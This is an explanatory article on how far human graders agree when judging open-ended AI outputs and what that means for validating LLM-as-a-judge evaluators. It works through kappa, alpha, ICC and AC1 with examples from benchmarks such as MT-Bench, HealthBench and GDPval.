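# How far human graders can agree on open-ended AI outputs, and what this means for automated evaluators

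## Grading open-ended outputs and measuring agreement

An open-ended output is an AI model's answer to a request that many different answers could satisfy, such as a piece of advice, a summary, a research report or a short story. No answer key settles its quality, so somebody has to judge it. Human grading is slow and costs money, so developers increasingly use automated evaluators, which are programs that grade outputs in place of people. Developers usually check an evaluator's grades against human grades before relying on it. But human graders often disagree about open-ended outputs, with one another and sometimes with their own earlier grades, which makes their grades an uncertain standard. Common measures of agreement can also give very different figures for the same set of grades, so how uncertain the standard looks depends partly on the measure used.

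How open-ended a grading task is depends on the question the grader answers as well as on the output. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) observes that people's judgments of how readable a text is will vary, because they depend on each person's own perception. People should vary less when they judge whether a given sentence follows from the text. A person grading one summary may well have to answer both questions.

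### Grading formats and automated evaluators

In many evaluations, graders score outputs on an ordered scale. For SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 summaries, three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. In other evaluations, graders decide whether an output passes or fails a criterion, which is one stated requirement in a list called a rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies such criteria to replies to users who show signs of psychosis. One criterion is whether the reply validates a delusion. Graders may also choose between two outputs, often with the option of a tie. The MT-Bench dataset records such choices between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions.

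The grading format limits what the grades can show. Choosing the better of two outputs doesn't show whether either is good, and a pass doesn't show how narrowly the output passed. A numerical score gives more information, provided that graders mean roughly the same thing by a 3.

Early automated evaluators such as ROUGE counted the word sequences that an output shared with a reference text. Today the evaluator is usually a large language model prompted with the task and the grading criteria, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The usual way to validate one is to have people grade a sample of the outputs and compare their grades with the evaluator's. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is a typical case. Its evaluator graded how models respond when a user disagrees with them, including whether the model maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned its claim. An expert then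 labelled a stratified random sample of 320 responses using the same codebook as in the evaluator's prompt. On what happened to the claim, the evaluator and the expert reached a Cohen's kappa (a measure explained below) of 0.52. Two human coders, working on a subset, reached 0.54 with each other. The human coders' figure helps to interpret the evaluator's, because disagreement between graders limits how well any evaluator can score against them.

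With more than one grader, developers also need a rule for combining the grades for each output into a gold label, the single grade they treat as correct. For pass-or-fail grades, the rule is usually a majority vote. For scores, studies of evaluators for software tasks typically take the median or mean rating and then report agreement with it, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). He and colleagues doubt, however, that a subjective question always has one correct grade. *Tiny Moves* (2026) was stricter, counting an error only if both graders had independently flagged it.

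The rule for handling disagreements between graders can change a model's score. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a language model break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with PhDs in tax law checked its work on 50 judgments. Both experts read 20 of these, and their lists of issues sometimes differed. The model had found 75.5% of the issues if an issue counted when either expert listed it, and 84.1% if both had to list it.

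Agreement among graders is evidence of reliability, meaning that another group of similar graders would give similar grades. It is much weaker evidence of validity, meaning that the grades measure the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, graders told to pass every summary shorter than 100 words would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would reveal very little about how good the summaries are. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

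### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand, and most validation studies report it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between an automated evaluator and human experts. Agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

The trouble is that some of this agreement would arise anyway. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of outputs without reading them. They will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, for a raw agreement of 82%. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

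κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Take two graders who judge 100 summaries, with these results:

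| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 60 | 15 |
| **First grader fails** | 10 | 15 |

The two graders agree on 60 + 15 = 75 summaries, so raw agreement is 75%. The first grader passed 75 summaries and the second passed 70. Two graders passing summaries at random at these rates would both pass 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of summaries and both fail 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so chance agreement is 60%. The actual graders exceeded chance by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

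The same number of disagreements, 25, gives a higher kappa with a mix of summaries in which passes and fails are about equally common. For example, both graders might pass 38 summaries and both fail 37, while only the first passes 13 and only the second passes 12. Raw agreement is still 75%, but chance agreement falls to 50% because neither grade is much more common than the other, so kappa rises to 0.50. A reader who saw only the two kappas might conclude that the second pair of graders had better instructions or more training, when the pairs differ only in how often each grade came up.

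This is one reason *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) warns against comparing kappa values from different studies except in broad terms.

### Ordered scales, larger panels and correlation

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a scale from 1 to 5 that seems wrong, since a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa assigns each pair of grades a cost, which is zero for a match, and compares the total cost with what chance would produce:

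weighted κ = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so a 1 against a 5 is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a 4 against a 5. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84 between its evaluator and the pooled labels of five experts on one ordered score. It treats the exact-match rate as an understatement of agreement because that rate counts a one-level miss as heavily as a larger one. That seems reasonable if a one-level difference has no practical consequence, but less so if the line between pass and fail falls between those two levels.

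Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but works for any number of graders, for ordered or unordered grades, and for panels in which some people skipped some outputs:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two grades would differ if drawn at random from the pool of all grades, regardless of who gave them. In the 100-summary example, the pool holds 145 passes and 55 fails, so two random draws differ about 40.1% of the time. The graders differed 25% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.401, or 0.376. This is almost the same as kappa, but the two measures are not strictly equivalent for two graders and unordered grades, although James describes them that way. Kappa's baseline uses each grader's own pass rate, while alpha's uses the pooled rate, so kappa comes out higher if one grader is much stricter than the other.

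Pooling the grades treats the graders as interchangeable, and Elangovan and colleagues object to treating people and programs that way. Chance-corrected measures come from work on human coders, whose errors are partly random. A language model's errors tend to be systematic, and a single coefficient does little to reveal them. When Elangovan and colleagues had the model Mistral Large score the coherence of the SummEval summaries, its alpha against the human median was 0.49. A plot of the scores showed that the model almost never gave a 5, although the human median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

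Correlation coefficients measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use only the order of the outputs. None of them is affected by a constant difference in strictness. If one grader gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is a perfect 1 and their raw agreement is zero. This may be harmless if a developer only wants to know which of two models writes better, but it matters a good deal if the developer plans to release a model once its average score passes 4.

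Elangovan and colleagues found that, for the relevance of SummEval summaries, the evaluator G-Eval had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the human median but an alpha of 0.25. Many readers would consider that correlation respectable, while the alpha is a failure by the usual standards. Short scales also complicate rank correlation. If graders score 100 outputs from 1 to 5, at least 20 outputs must share a score, and statisticians dispute how well rank measures handle so many ties. The correlation can also depend on which average is used. In one comparison, it was 0.49 with median scores and 0.60 with mean scores.

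The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs themselves. In its common form for a single grader,

ICC = output variance / (output variance + grader variance + leftover variance)

where grader variance reflects the fact that some people are stricter than others, and leftover variance covers everything else. Geijer and colleagues list four choices that anyone computing an ICC has to make. Did the same graders score every output? Are they a sample from a larger population of graders, or the only ones of interest? Does the figure describe one grader's scores or the average of several? And should a constant difference in strictness count as disagreement?

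These choices can affect the ICC more than the data do. Suppose the output variance is 1.0 and the strictness and residual variances are 0.5 each. The ICC for one grader is 0.50 if strictness counts. If it does not, the strictness variance drops out and the ICC is 0.67. Averaging three graders divides both error variances by three, which raises the ICC to 0.75 if strictness counts and 0.86 if it does not. All four values correctly describe the same scores. Geijer and colleagues consider an ICC impossible to understand if the write-up omits its settings.

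### When nearly every output gets the same grade

Capable models produce many outputs that graders consider good, so grades often bunch at the top of the scale. Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when this happens, and the grades that Piccioli and colleagues collected on their legal summaries show how serious the problem can be.

The two tax-law experts independently scored several qualities of the model's text for 28 legal issues, each from 1 to 5. On the form of the summaries (coherence, readability and legal terminology), they gave identical scores for 22 of the 28 (78.6%) and never differed by more than a point, but weighted kappa was −0.11, nominally worse than chance.

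The published averages are enough to reconstruct how the experts graded. One gave a 4 to four summaries and the other gave a 4 to two different summaries. All their other grades were 5s. Two graders assigning 4s and 5s at random at those rates would agree 80.6% of the time. The experts agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is negative. But it depends on only a few grades. Kappa would have been 0.26 if one of the second expert's 4s had gone to a summary that the first expert also gave a 4, and 0.63 if both had.

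Kappa was just as erratic for other qualities in the same study. The experts gave identical scores 89.3% of the time on both the legal language of the issues and the account of the judge's reasoning, but quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.74 for the language and 0.13 for the reasoning. On legal language, all the disagreements were by one point, and the experts had marked down some of the same issues. On reasoning, two of the three disagreements were by more than one point, and the experts rarely gave low marks to the same accounts. Both experts gave every statement of the case's outcome a 5, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

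Piccioli and colleagues anticipated this and chose a different main statistic, Gwet's AC2, which never fell below 0.93 and was 0.98 for the form of the summaries. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1, and both have the same structure as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. For pass/fail grades, if graders pass a share π of outputs overall, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π). This never exceeds one half, and it shrinks as the grades concentrate in one category, while kappa's estimate grows. The table below applies kappa and AC1 to the 100 summaries and adds a third case in which the graders never agree on a fail.

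| Both pass | Both fail | Only first passes | Only second passes | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 37 | 13 | 12 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| 75 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 75% | −0.14 | 0.68 |

Some statisticians would use AC1 instead of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. When asked whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, the evaluators nearly always answered "individuals". Observed agreement on this question was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 might always be appropriate.

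That goes too far, because a low kappa beside high raw agreement is sometimes a true warning. In the last row of the table, AC1 is at its highest even though the two graders never marked the same summary as bad. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an evaluator judged whether responses described their own work faithfully, and it agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105. It had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Its kappa is zero, while its AC1 would be about 0.97 by the formula above. Kappa is the more useful statistic here for anyone who wants the evaluator to catch inaccurate descriptions.

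AC2 on a five-point scale deserves particular caution because, with quadratic weights, a one-point difference counts as about 94% of a match. Two people who each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every summary could therefore expect an AC2 of about 0.94, slightly above the lowest value in the legal study. The study's high AC2 values show that the experts' scores were rarely or never far apart, but not that the experts could tell better summaries from worse ones. The kappas are too unstable to settle that question because the sample contained too few poor summaries. The remedy would be to grade more of them.

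### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, customarily using a scale from a 1977 paper by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They offered the scale as a guideline and, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

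Recent studies apply these labels inconsistently. *AppellateGen* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.452 between its evaluator and legal experts "substantial", though Landis and Koch would have called it moderate. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) puts the usual threshold for substantial agreement at 0.70, so a kappa of 0.67 falls short. The study of replies to users with psychosis counts 0.68 as substantial. Content analysts, who work mostly with Krippendorff's alpha, are stricter. They customarily rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, draw tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below that, including some with agreement that Landis and Koch would have called substantial.

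A fixed threshold also ignores how the number came about. Kappa for the 100 summaries moves from fair to moderate when the mix of good and bad ones changes, even though the number of disagreements stays at 25. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, merging four possible outcomes for a claim into two raised kappa from 0.52 to 0.67, which is from moderate to substantial on the customary scale, although no grader had revised a grade. The labels do not carry over to other coefficients either. Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply them to AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

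The choice of statistic can decide whether an evaluator passes. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used four language models to check the contents of disaster situation reports. Its research plan required agreement of at least 0.7 with human labels but did not name a measure. All four models met the requirement on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. Another model reached a kappa of 0.76 on reports written by professionals and 0.47 on reports written by machines, so its overall kappa would have been a poor guide to how it handled the machine-written reports, which were the focus of the study.

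A developer needs to know which mistakes the evaluator makes and whether they would change a decision. The bibliography study partly answered these questions. Its evaluator and a human checker agreed on 419 of 521 bibliographic fields, and the evaluator's mistakes were mostly too harsh. When the researchers replaced the evaluator's labels with the human ones on those fields, the overall accuracy figure moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. A kappa of 0.67 was therefore good enough for estimating overall accuracy, but it could be far too low for an evaluator that had to decide whether to show each medical answer to patients.

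## How much agreement graders reach in practice

In recent studies of open-ended outputs, raw agreement between human graders ranges from 57% to over 90%. That spread partly reflects differences of opinion, but it also reflects how many options the graders had, whether a near miss earned partial credit, and whether nearly every output deserved the same grade. Chance-corrected figures are easier to compare. Where a study published only raw agreement, the corrected figures below use kappa's formula and assume that a guessing grader would pick each option equally often. Real graders usually favour some options, which makes chance matches more common, so these corrected figures tend to be a little too high.

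### Preferences between chat responses

The often-quoted figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Two graders preferred the same answer 81% of the time on the opening questions and 82% on the follow-ups. Both figures exclude comparisons that either grader called a tie. With ties included, agreement was 63% and 67%.

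Graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 33% with three. Correcting for this gives agreement of about 0.63 without ties and between 0.45 and 0.50 with them. On opening questions, both graders named a winner in 479 of the 721 comparisons. In the other 242, at least one grader called a tie, and, by subtraction, both did in only about 66. Excluding ties therefore raises agreement by removing the third of the comparisons on which graders agreed least.

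The six models also varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 was also used as an automated evaluator, and its agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most mismatched ones. People probably find mismatched pairs easier to judge too. If so, a benchmark comparing only today's leading models would show lower agreement than MT-Bench did.

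Agreement is much lower in two larger datasets, whose requests come mainly from real users. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual grades in both. In MultiPref, four graders judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses, marking one response as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. Their quadratic-weighted kappa, which is zero when agreement is at chance level, was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five graders scored each response in 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a grader's two scores as that grader's preference, which gave a kappa of 0.389.

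HelpSteer2's higher kappa does not necessarily mean that its graders had more similar opinions, because they scored responses separately while MultiPref's graders compared them directly. Data cleaning also affects measured agreement. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. Agreement computed from the public release would therefore be higher than the graders' actual agreement.

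Zhang and colleagues also found that on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, graders disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These include the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which one grader significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second.

The share of response pairs on which a panel is not unanimous grows with the number of graders, so it is not comparable to a disagreement rate for two people. If each grader independently favours the more popular response 90% of the time, two graders would split on 18% of pairs, while a panel of four would not be unanimous on 34%.

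Two smaller collections show higher agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three graders judged each of 400 comparisons from dementia-care dialogues, with three possible labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.52, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59. With this many grades, the two coefficients should be almost identical if both treat the labels as unordered, so alpha was probably calculated with partial credit for cases where one grader called a tie and another had a preference.

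In *TaP* (2025), graders chose between two responses or called a tie on 300 randomly selected samples, and their raw agreement approached 80%. Correcting for chance agreement of 33% gives about 0.7, the highest figure for any of these preference datasets. If the graders seldom called ties, chance agreement was closer to 50% and the corrected figure is closer to 0.6.

People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time.

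One would expect graders to agree least on creative writing, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences often diverged on such requests. For example, two graders reading a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" may like different verses. In their samples of response pairs on which graders disagreed, aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of those from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. We can't tell from these shares of disagreements whether people agree less about a poem than about an explanation of hot pot, because we don't know how many requests called for creative writing or how often graders agreed on them.

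### Scores for single responses

Agreement on scores for single responses looks similar. For the InFoBench dataset, three specialists in natural language processing scored 250 responses on a scale of 1 to 5. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that the correlation between their scores was 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. The specialists probably agreed more on the harder tasks because the quality of the responses varied more there. When nearly every response is good, scores correlate poorly even if the graders share a standard.

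Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students scored 25 items from MT-Bench and 25 from SummEval on a scale from 0 to 5. The ICC for the average of all twelve graders' scores was 0.899 for MT-Bench and 0.930 for SummEval. The ICC for a single grader would be lower.

Averaging twelve graders divides the error variance by twelve, so the ICC of a single grader can be calculated from the ICC of the average. For MT-Bench, an ICC of 0.899 means that the error variance in the averaged scores is 1/0.899 − 1, or 0.112, times the output variance. For one grader it is twelve times as large, or 1.35 times the output variance, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 1.35), or about 0.43. The same calculation gives about 0.53 for SummEval. The average of a dozen graders can therefore be reliable even though any two of them differ considerably.

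### Professional work

Experienced professionals might agree more when they judge work in their own field. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, with 220 tasks in its public set. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with one by a human professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average. They were not told which was which, although stylistic habits may sometimes have given the model away.

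The agreement metric converts each expert's verdict to a number: 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Averaged over samples, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between OpenAI's automated evaluator and the experts. Both figures exclude 12 tasks that the automated evaluator could not grade reliably.

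The half credit means that guessing does quite well. If two graders chose among the three verdicts at random, nine combinations would be equally likely. Three of them match, four set a tie against a win, and two are opposite, so the expected score is

(3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 9 = 5/9 = 55.6%

The experts' agreement was 15.2 points above the level expected from guessing, out of a possible 44.4, which gives a corrected figure of 0.34. The automated evaluator was 10.1 points above that level, or 0.23 after correction. By raw percentage, the evaluator looks almost as good as another expert, but its margin over guessing was only about two-thirds of the experts' margin.

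Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less applicable because the verdicts are ordered. This is not a strong reason, because alpha and weighted kappa both handle ordered verdicts.

Agreement was lower for more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to weaker models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. The agreement expected by chance also differs between models. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the human ones in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o but only 52% of the time about GPT-5. Raw agreement should therefore fall as models approach human quality, even if graders become no worse at judging them.

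In a follow-up exercise, other experts rated how seriously GPT-5 had failed in deliverables that had lost to the human version. In 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the original verdict and considered the model's deliverable better.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement, 94.4%. Its benchmark has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. Three evaluators independently judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decided.

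In 2025 the evaluators rejected nearly all of the six agents' deliverables, with acceptance rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95.1% of the time. The evaluators probably did somewhat better than guessing, because they must individually have accepted more deliverables than the majority did, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. If 94.4% is the share of agreeing pairs, the published rates are compatible with a kappa between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on how often acceptances were unanimous.

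Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex. The level of agreement expected by chance has fallen. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reports an acceptance rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Evaluators who accepted work at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time. The 94.4% agreement from 2025 is therefore almost useless as a guide to how well evaluators agree about current models' work.

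The Remote Labor Index also compares agents with one another, and those comparisons are more informative. Evaluators could favour either deliverable or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35. Evaluators favoured opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. In most disagreements, one evaluator favoured a deliverable and another called the two equal.

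These details make it possible to put three studies on one scale. If graders get half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, as in GDPval, agreement is roughly 75% on the Remote Labor Index comparisons, about 75% on MT-Bench's opening questions and 78% on its follow-ups, and 71% on GDPval. These figures lie within seven points of one another, while the published ones ranged from 57% to 82%. The comparison is still rough, because the half credit raises measured agreement for graders who call many ties.

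FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers wrote the rubrics for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective" and describe several rounds of review, but they don't report any measure of agreement between maintainers working independently.

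That agreement could matter a good deal, because a change scores zero if it fails any criterion the rubric marks as a blocker. One task required a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the other lines the old way. Users would see the same output, but this was a blocker under the task's rubric because a later edit to the function could separate the lines. Another maintainer might have considered it a minor style issue and given the change most of the marks.

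### Medical answers

The largest set of expert grades here comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of AI responses to health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 pass-or-fail judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77.0% of all judgments were passes.

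Raw agreement was therefore 77.5%. At that pass rate, two random grades would differ about 35% of the time, so kappa is much lower:

chance disagreement = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

κ ≈ 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

This is approximate because some cases had up to five graders, and a single dissenter was enough to count a case as a disagreement. The effect is small because cases averaged only 2.06 judgments. Counting disagreeing pairs of physicians instead gives a disagreement rate of about 22.0% and a kappa of 0.38.

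Some of this agreement arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Two physicians who know that a criterion is easy to meet will both tend to pass responses on it, whether or not they notice the same things in a particular response. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variation in grades to the criterion. For pass-or-fail grades, a kappa calculated from the pooled pass rate is also the share of variation that two graders have in common. Removing the criterion's share leaves (0.36 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.24, as a rough estimate of typical agreement on a single criterion. A developer comparing how well two responses meet the same criterion should probably expect agreement nearer to 0.24 than to 0.36.

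Disagreement also varied with the subject of the criteria, from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for those about seeking more context from the user. It was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals. The rates alone don't show whether physicians were really more divided about seeking context, because chance disagreement would also be higher if fewer responses passed.

Physicians disagree about patients as well as about AI responses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. In field trials of a standard psychiatric manual, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. The HealthBench physicians were not unusually inconsistent by those standards.

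### Narrow questions

People can agree much more closely about open-ended outputs when the question is narrow. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Their rubric prohibits specific behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or a daily routine. Each of three pairs of people judged whether 30 responses broke one stated requirement. Across the 90 responses, raw agreement was 88.9% and kappa was 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, so neither verdict was much more common than the other.

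The figure varied among the pairs of graders, with kappas of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93. A second study, of 180 new responses, gave a similar overall result, with 86.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.73. It included 20 responses for each of nine requirements, which shows how much the wording of the question matters:

| Requirement: the chatbot should not... | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| invent personal information about itself | 95% | 0.90 |
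| use "we" as if it were human | 95% | 0.90 |
| flatter the user | 90% | 0.76 |
| defer to the user's mistaken or doubtful claims | 80% | 0.57 |
| imitate casual human speech | 75% | 0.47 |

With 20 responses per requirement, one disagreement moves raw agreement by five percentage points, so the order of the requirements could easily change in a larger sample. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to attribute to the small sample. Graders can check whether a response claims to have had breakfast, but they have to decide for themselves when a casual tone becomes an attempt to seem human.

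HealthBench physicians also applied written criteria to single responses, but their kappa was less than half as high. Written criteria are evidently not enough to make graders agree when applying them still requires difficult judgment.

Human agreement was very high on two other datasets. People agreed on more than 90% of pairs in LLMBar, which tests whether an evaluator can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* notes that some of the pairs were "specifically designed to mislead LLMs", so a pair that is hard for a model may be easy for a person. For *PairPref* (2026), two people judged whether a user's known preference was relevant in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25%, with a kappa of 0.985. Neither task involves judging how good a response is overall, so these figures are poor targets for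 a panel that has to judge advice or reports.

### The range these figures support

The table gives the main results for pairs or panels of graders. Where it lists no raw agreement, the study reported a chance-corrected coefficient instead.

| Judgment | Graders | Raw agreement | Chance level | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chat response, MultiPref | Four per pair | | | 0.27 |
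| Better professional deliverable, GDPval | Experts in the occupation | 70.8% | 55.6% | 0.34 |
| Better AI deliverable, Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators | 56.9% | 33% | 0.35 |
| Medical response meets a criterion, HealthBench | Usually two physicians | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| More helpful chat response, HelpSteer2 | Three to five per pair | | | 0.39 |
| Better chat response, MT-Bench with ties | Mostly graduate students | 63–67% | 33% | 0.45–0.50 |
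| Better dementia-care dialogue | Three per pair | | | 0.52 |
| Better chat response, MT-Bench without ties | Mostly graduate students | 81–82% | 50% | 0.62–0.64 |
| Better response, TaP | Human annotators | nearly 80% | 33% | about 0.7 |
| Response breaks a narrow requirement, EUDAIMONIA | Two per response | 88.9% | 54% | 0.76 |

The corrected figures use different coefficients and notions of chance, so we can't conclude from them that HelpSteer2's graders agreed more than GDPval's experts. The broad pattern is more trustworthy. Most figures for overall quality and for medical criteria lie between about 0.25 and 0.55, as do the single-grader estimates from Li and colleagues' scores. Of the two higher figures for overall preferences, one leaves out ties and the other depends on a generous assumption about chance. Kappa can exceed 0.7 when questions are narrow and the evidence is visible.

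The professionals and physicians are both in the lower range, so expertise does not obviously improve agreement. A kappa of 0.4 is therefore ordinary for open-ended work and is not by itself a sign of careless grading. For overall quality, none of these studies reached the 0.80 that content analysts customarily require.

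## Why graders disagree

Graders disagree a lot about overall quality, with kappa mostly between 0.25 and 0.55, and the remedy depends on the cause. More careful graders would help if people are skimming, but not if they like different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the grader. Developers would probably find it more useful to group them by what would resolve the disagreement.

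Suppose two people score an answer to "Is coffee good for you?", and one gives it a 4 and the other a 3. The stricter score could be a slip, if that grader skimmed the answer and missed a good point. The question doesn't reveal who is asking, so the grader may have pictured someone with high blood pressure. Some people dislike long answers, and some rarely give a 4 to anything. The answer may also sit on the border between a 3 and a 4, where either score is a reasonable guess. Three experiments help to tell these explanations apart:

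| Source of disagreement | The same people grade again | Everyone gets the missing context | Scores are adjusted for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | Mostly disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Underspecified request | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |
| Differing taste | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Differing strictness | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Outputs too close to tell apart | Comes and goes | Remains | Remains |

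These are pure cases, and a real disagreement can have several causes at once. Slips and close calls both change on regrading, but a grader who sees the two grades side by side will usually recognise a slip as a mistake, while a close call can go either way every time. Close calls also disappear if one of the outputs becomes clearly worse. If all three experiments fail, the remaining cause is taste. Taste also shows in the same person's other grades. Someone who chose the shorter answer in nine of the last ten comparisons will probably do so again.

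A cheaper way to check for slips than regrading is to see whether a second group of graders disagrees on the same outputs as the first. Slips should be more or less random, so they are unlikely to make both groups disagree on the same outputs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models as the second group, on texts that people had labelled with a codebook. The models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people, which suggests that the texts or the codebook were ambiguous.

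This kind of evidence is much weaker for the quality of summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the SummEval scores and found that its prediction errors for human graders and for 17 language models had a correlation of only 0.15. This low correlation doesn't show that the human disagreements were careless mistakes, because a summary can be hard for people to judge but easy for a language model.

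### Level, pattern and occasion noise

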